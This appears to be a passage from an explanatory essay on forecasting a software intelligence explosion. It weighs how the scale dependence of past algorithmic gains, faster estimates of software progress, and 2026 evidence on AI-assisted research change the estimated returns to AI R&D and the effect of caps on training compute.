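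There is some evidence that AI systems' research taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This is limited evidence because Anthropic was testing its own model. Choosing among possible next steps is also easier than predicting which new idea will benefit from scale.

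Judgement about scale also depends on information that only large training runs provide. Douglas gave this as a reason why laboratories keep training big models instead of using all their compute for experiments. AI systems doing research could study the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, more than any person could absorb, and might predict new results much better than people do. But if few of those experiments were large, the systems would learn little about the improvements that are hardest to spot.

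Not all progress needs large training runs. Forethought compares AI research to a search with several possible routes, such as better experiments, better data or better tools around an existing model. On this view, an explosion needs only one route that doesn't run short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues are less optimistic about narrow improvements. Low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, and rapid gains in one component matter less and less if the others don't improve too. They expect such gains to produce spurts of growth that may not last.

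### Experiments that would narrow the range

Researchers have begun two of the three kinds of experiment that bear directly on the disagreement. In one, they train old and new methods at several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did up to about 10^17 FLOP. In the other, they separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, as the 2026 experiment with recipes and text collections did up to 10^19 FLOP. Both have been far smaller than a frontier run, which few organisations can afford.

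A third approach is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they improve a model. This would measure α and σ without relying on what companies decided to buy. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed this experiment among the data they would like laboratories to produce, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

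The survey could detect strong complementarity, because doubling both inputs would then help much more than the two separate gains multiplied together. But managers' guesses are not precise enough to distinguish the values of ρ that matter most here. Suppose α is 1/2 and progress is proportional to research effort. With a ρ of −0.2, doubling either input speeds up progress 1.40-fold, and the two gains multiply to 1.95, compared with 2 for doubling both. An experiment with a much larger increase in labour could plausibly detect the difference, since a hundredfold increase would speed up progress sixfold with a ρ of −0.2 and tenfold with a ρ of 0. Hiring a hundred times as many people for a trial is impossible, but it may be possible to run a hundred times as many AI researchers on a small problem with a fixed experiment budget.

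## Does correcting for scale make a fast takeoff less likely or more likely?

Forecasters need little arithmetic to apply the scaling results to r, the returns to software R&D. In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought converts the two totals from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper into doubling times. The 21,400-fold gain along the compute frontier is a doubling every 7 months and the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP is a doubling every 13 months, so progress at fixed compute was about half as fast.

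Since r is proportional to the number of doublings, the median r of 1.2 in Forethought's simulation would fall to about 0.6, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down instead of speeding up. The current version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues implies a smaller correction. It puts the frontier gain at about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, and its experiments imply about 1.58-fold a year at 10^18 FLOP. With those rates, r falls to 0.74.

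Epoch AI's article on software progress corrects in the other direction. Several published estimates of r assume that software improves threefold a year, while the article's best guess is tenfold when post-training is included. The article predicts that this change would raise r several-fold. But in the simple formula r is proportional to the logarithm of the rate, so it slightly more than doubles, from 1.2 to 2.5.

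The two corrections put r on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, at 0.6 and 2.5. If the first doubling takes about 11 days (the simulation's median), software has no ceiling, and the diminishing returns to parallel research match the paper's median value, a thousandfold improvement takes 98 days with r at 1.2 and 230 days with r at 0.6. The correction that lowers r to 0.6 also lowers the historical rate of progress, so AI researchers start from a slower pace, which doubles the 230 days to about 15 months. With r at 2.5 and a correspondingly faster starting pace, the same improvement takes about a month.

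### Correcting for the same thing twice

Both substitutions are imperfect, partly because Forethought's derivation of r already corrects for each effect. It multiplies r by 9/16 because researchers on fixed hardware never reach new scales, so halving the final figure applies almost the same correction twice. Replacing the 9/16 with the ratio from the scaling experiments, about 0.51, lowers r only to 1.1.

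The tenfold rate has a similar overlap, because it includes post-training and Forethought had already multiplied r by 1.45 for post-training. With that adjustment, threefold pretraining progress is equivalent to about 4.9-fold a year. Increasing the rate from 4.9-fold to tenfold raises r to 1.7, not 2.5.

A faster rate also uses up the available improvements sooner. Forethought assumes that r loses a tenth of its starting value with every tenfold gain in software, and it allows for three such gains by 2030. At tenfold progress a year, software would make about six by 2030, so r would lose 60% of its starting value instead of 30%, which brings it back down to about 1.

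| Change to Forethought's estimate | Median r | Chance that progress accelerates at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Halve r for scale | 0.6 | 27% |
| Use 10× a year instead of 3× | 2.5 | 92% |
| Make both changes | 1.3 | 61% |
| Replace the existing scale step instead of adding one | 1.1 | 53% |
| Use 10× a year, counting post-training once | 1.7 | 75% |
| Same, with software closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.0 | 49% |

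The probabilities in the table use a range as wide as Forethought's, from a third of the median to three times the median. Once the overlaps are removed, the scale correction barely changes the forecast, and the correction for faster progress may not change it much either, mostly because Forethought had already allowed for both effects. The 9/16 figure came from two studies of image classifiers, so it is partly luck that it is close to the language-model ratio.

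Epoch AI's author isn't sure how fast software improved before the recent expansion of post-training, and thinks progress may have sped up. A forecaster who uses a recent rate of software progress should also use the growth in research effort for the same period. That growth has been rapid, which would lower the estimate of r.

### Fixed at what level?

The 13-month doubling time describes runs of 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the compute in a frontier run. A takeoff would begin with compute fixed at the frontier, where the same inventions produce larger gains. At 10^25 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' formulas give a gain of about 2,300-fold for replacing an LSTM with a Transformer and about 46-fold for switching from Kaplan's scaling recipe to Chinchilla's. The largest training runs behind the Transformer figure used about 10^17 FLOP, so these numbers show only what the formulas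 imply.

If a developer had trained at 10^25 FLOP throughout 2017 to 2025, its gain over the LSTM would be about 4,700-fold, including a further factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. That is one doubling every 8 months, which matches the halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated from the historical record. On paper, the slowdown at fixed compute disappears if the fixed level is high enough. The gain along the frontier in 2025 depends on the size of runs that year, so a developer who had always trained at that size would show the same total.

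The total comes from very few events, however. The Transformer appeared in 2017 and Chinchilla scaling in 2022, and a developer who already had one or both would have gained much less over the same eight years:

| Method the developer starts with | Gain over eight years at 10^25 FLOP | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4,700× | 8 months |
| Transformer with Kaplan's recipe | 120× | 14 months |
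| Transformer with Chinchilla's recipe | 2.6× | Almost 6 years |

These gains exclude better data and post-training. Today's developers already use mixture-of-experts, so they are past the last row. Their further progress in architecture and scaling recipes therefore depends on whether another change that large exists and how soon someone finds it.

Gundlach and colleagues describe this kind of progress as long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They estimate that the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain by 2023. A smooth rate describes such progress poorly, especially over a period as short as a takeoff.

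For illustration, suppose that large switches arrive at random, on average once every four years, and that automated researchers find them eight times as often. A year of takeoff would then include two switches on average, but about one such year in seven would include none. If automated researchers found them only twice as often, which is the bottom of Forethought's range, three years in five would include none. The simulation treats software as improving in steady doublings, so it leaves out this source of variation.

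### Why progress could stall

Epoch AI's main objection to existing forecasts is that they leave out the growth of training runs as a cause of software progress. Some models attribute that progress to research labor alone, and others to labor and the compute for experiments. Epoch AI knows of none that includes the size of the final training run. If scaling up two old inventions produced most of the measured gain, the models attribute too much progress to researchers, and their estimates of r are too high.

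An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how extreme the error could be. Researchers usually assume that

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. To illustrate the opposite extreme, the appendix uses

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. Automated researchers could then improve A a thousandfold overnight, and capability would not rise until someone built more data centers. An observer would not notice this limit in the historical record, because dividing capability by compute would show software progress rising exactly as fast as compute, and the observer would attribute that progress to research.

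The formula is deliberately extreme. The speedrun and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b contradict it, since both show large gains without larger training runs. But a weaker version of the limit would be hard to detect in data from a period when T was always growing.

Fixed compute could also make good ideas harder to recognize. Epoch AI's author suggests that two post-training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and training models to reason, would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Both probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do harm in small runs and help only in large ones, so limits on compute would make them harder to discover as well as to use.

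Automated AI researchers may also help least with the inventions that mattered most. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work such as making models run faster more than work on architectures, because the results take fewer resources to check. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, scale-dependent changes supplied 88% of the logarithmic gain. If the past pattern holds, automation would mainly accelerate the kind of work behind the other 12%.

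Epoch AI's author also doubts that breakthroughs at fixed compute are easy to find. A single method with a huge gain at today's scale, or a great many small gains added together, could drive an explosion without larger runs, but people would probably have found such methods already if they were easy to find. This is a fair point about human researchers, but it is weaker evidence about what a much larger workforce could find. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's current compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems, while the companies now employ thousands.

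### Why it could speed up instead

Forethought's notes contrast two accounts of where improvements come from. If improvements are scale-independent, researchers draw from one pool that stays the same as runs grow, and past rates are a reasonable guide to the future. If improvements are scale-dependent, each level of compute opens a new pool. Researchers explore it gradually as more of them get enough hardware, and they move to the next pool when frontier runs get larger.

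In the second picture, the historical rate was measured on pools of algorithms that the field has already left. The pool at the takeoff's level of compute might offer less progress or far more. Forethought gives the example of a software intelligence explosion that begins after training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP, when many algorithms that were out of reach at 10^27 might become available. Timing also matters, because AI researchers who take over just after a large expansion of hardware would find a nearly untouched pool, while those who take over after years of constant compute would find one that people had already searched.

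Forethought thinks there is probably more room for algorithmic progress at larger scales, and offers two analogies. The human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. And organizing 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organizing 10 people well. The brain analogy is weak support because it shows a gain from scale itself, not that larger systems leave more for designers to discover. The organization analogy is more relevant, but it's hard to know how well it applies to neural networks.

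Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. They suggest that nobody has identified an architecture that would produce superintelligence but needs more compute than we have, because people without that compute have no reason to look for one and no way to test it. By the same reasoning, a field with fixed hardware would look for methods that suit the hardware it has, as some academic groups already do. The speedrun's 1.6-fold yearly gain fits this view because it is larger than the scaling experiments predicted for small Transformers in recent years, although it is still well under the usual threefold.

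An Epoch AI author thinks the compute bottleneck may apply less to progress from data, and raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven only by better reinforcement learning environments. It is unknown whether this would work.

Companies would keep installing new chips during a takeoff, which could relax the limit, but this wouldn't help much if the takeoff were fast. If training runs grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, and gains rose as steeply with compute as they did in the comparison with the LSTM, the growth would add only about a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency over one year and about a fourfold gain over a three-year takeoff.

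### How far the forecasters have moved

Forethought's notes describe the scale dependence of past algorithms as weak evidence that inferences from past to future progress are invalid. They also describe it as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of a forecaster's model. The weakest step in the argument is the inference from pretraining loss to real abilities, where the evidence is inconclusive.

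After reviewing the evidence, Epoch AI's author thinks an explosion is "less likely than before", because he expects strong compute bottlenecks, though not strong enough to rule it out. He thinks automated research would definitely speed up AI progress, and he sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

That 15% is within Forethought's 10–40% range for the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. So a writer who leans against an explosion and an organization that takes the idea seriously give similar odds to roughly the same extreme outcome. They disagree mostly about the middle cases, in which software progress runs several times faster for a year or two.

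Other forecasters gave similar odds for a milder event. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey that asked about effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) put it at 8%. Hardware growth also counted toward the threefold acceleration, so it would be easier to reach than a software-only explosion.

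### Forecasts under a cap on training runs

Some proposals would limit the compute used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. It notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. The proposal therefore adds a ban on some AI research, which it describes as controversial and normally a bad idea.

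How soon a cap stops working depends on the rate of progress for runs of that size. Forethought puts today's largest runs at about 10^26 FLOP, so the limit fails to hold back today's level of ability once methods become 100 times as efficient:

| Yearly gain for runs at the cap | Basis | Years until a capped run matches today's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Usual estimate | 4 |
| 1.9× | Doubling every 13 months | 7 |
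| 1.57× | Data and recipes together, at 10^19 FLOP | 10 |
| 1.24× | Recipes only, at 10^19 FLOP | 21 |

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggested and that the case for banning research is weaker. This is the most direct use of the scale correction, because a cap holds run size fixed, as the experiments at fixed training budgets did. The extrapolation also covers only five or six orders of magnitude in run size, and the cap is below today's frontier.

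The longer times may be overestimates. A cap on individual runs doesn't limit the total stock of machines, so developers could run ever more experiments below the limit. They would also have a strong reason to look for methods that suit capped runs. And a developer could train a capped model on the outputs of an existing larger one, which would transfer some of the larger model's abilities without breaking the limit.

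Forethought thinks it would be much harder to hold back research while training runs keep growing. *AI 2040*, another proposal, would let runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. But larger runs make scale-dependent inventions easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, Forethought argues, a researcher would need little skill to notice even a bad version, because it might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version. For takeoff forecasts, this means that growth in compute can restart software progress even after governments or companies have tried to limit it.

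### The feedback loop in 2026

By 2026 forecasters could also look directly for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%. These figures measure AI's share of the work, not how much it speeds up the research.

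Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues built. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with all other inputs constant, if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which is 1 in their calibration;
- the effect of software efficiency on capability, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency;
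- the increase in research effort from one more index point, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this takeoff model, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by at least about 15%.

Recent experience suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI sped up engineering work. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be 2–4% a point. Reaching the threshold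 over the same 16 points would have taken a total gain of about tenfold.

But the threshold depends on the disputed rate of software progress. If research effort still grows threefold a year, other rates that Cunningham and colleagues list give quite different answers:

| Software progress a year | Basis | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
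| 2.5× | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | Their calibration | 15% |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 7% |

If the historical rate was tenfold a year, 9% is already above the threshold, but if it was 1.5-fold, AI would have to help more than four times as much as the engineers' reports suggest. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that their figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of training compute, and that better algorithms might affect capability differently if their gains depend on scale. The finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore uncertain, because the historical rate is uncertain.

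They also expect the third number to rise. GPT-5 helped researchers much more than GPT-4 did, whereas the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 made almost no difference to research. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

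Chan and colleagues similarly judge that gains from automation haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They are more optimistic about what happens after full automation. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those estimates come from the same historical record, and halving them for scale gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1.

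The most recent estimate, from October 2026, partly avoids the problem by measuring the compute needed to run models. Tadepalli's main figure is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls about 3.2-fold a year after subtracting improvements in hardware. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, who inferred it from the prices of openly available models. Because it covers few models over a short time, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the rate to 2.5-fold. Given 2.4-fold growth in research staff, the combined rate implies returns of just over 1, while the 3.2-fold figure alone would imply about 1.4. Scale could still affect both. A small model that matches last year's best score may have learned from a much larger one, so some of the fall in the compute needed to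 run models may depend on training runs having grown.
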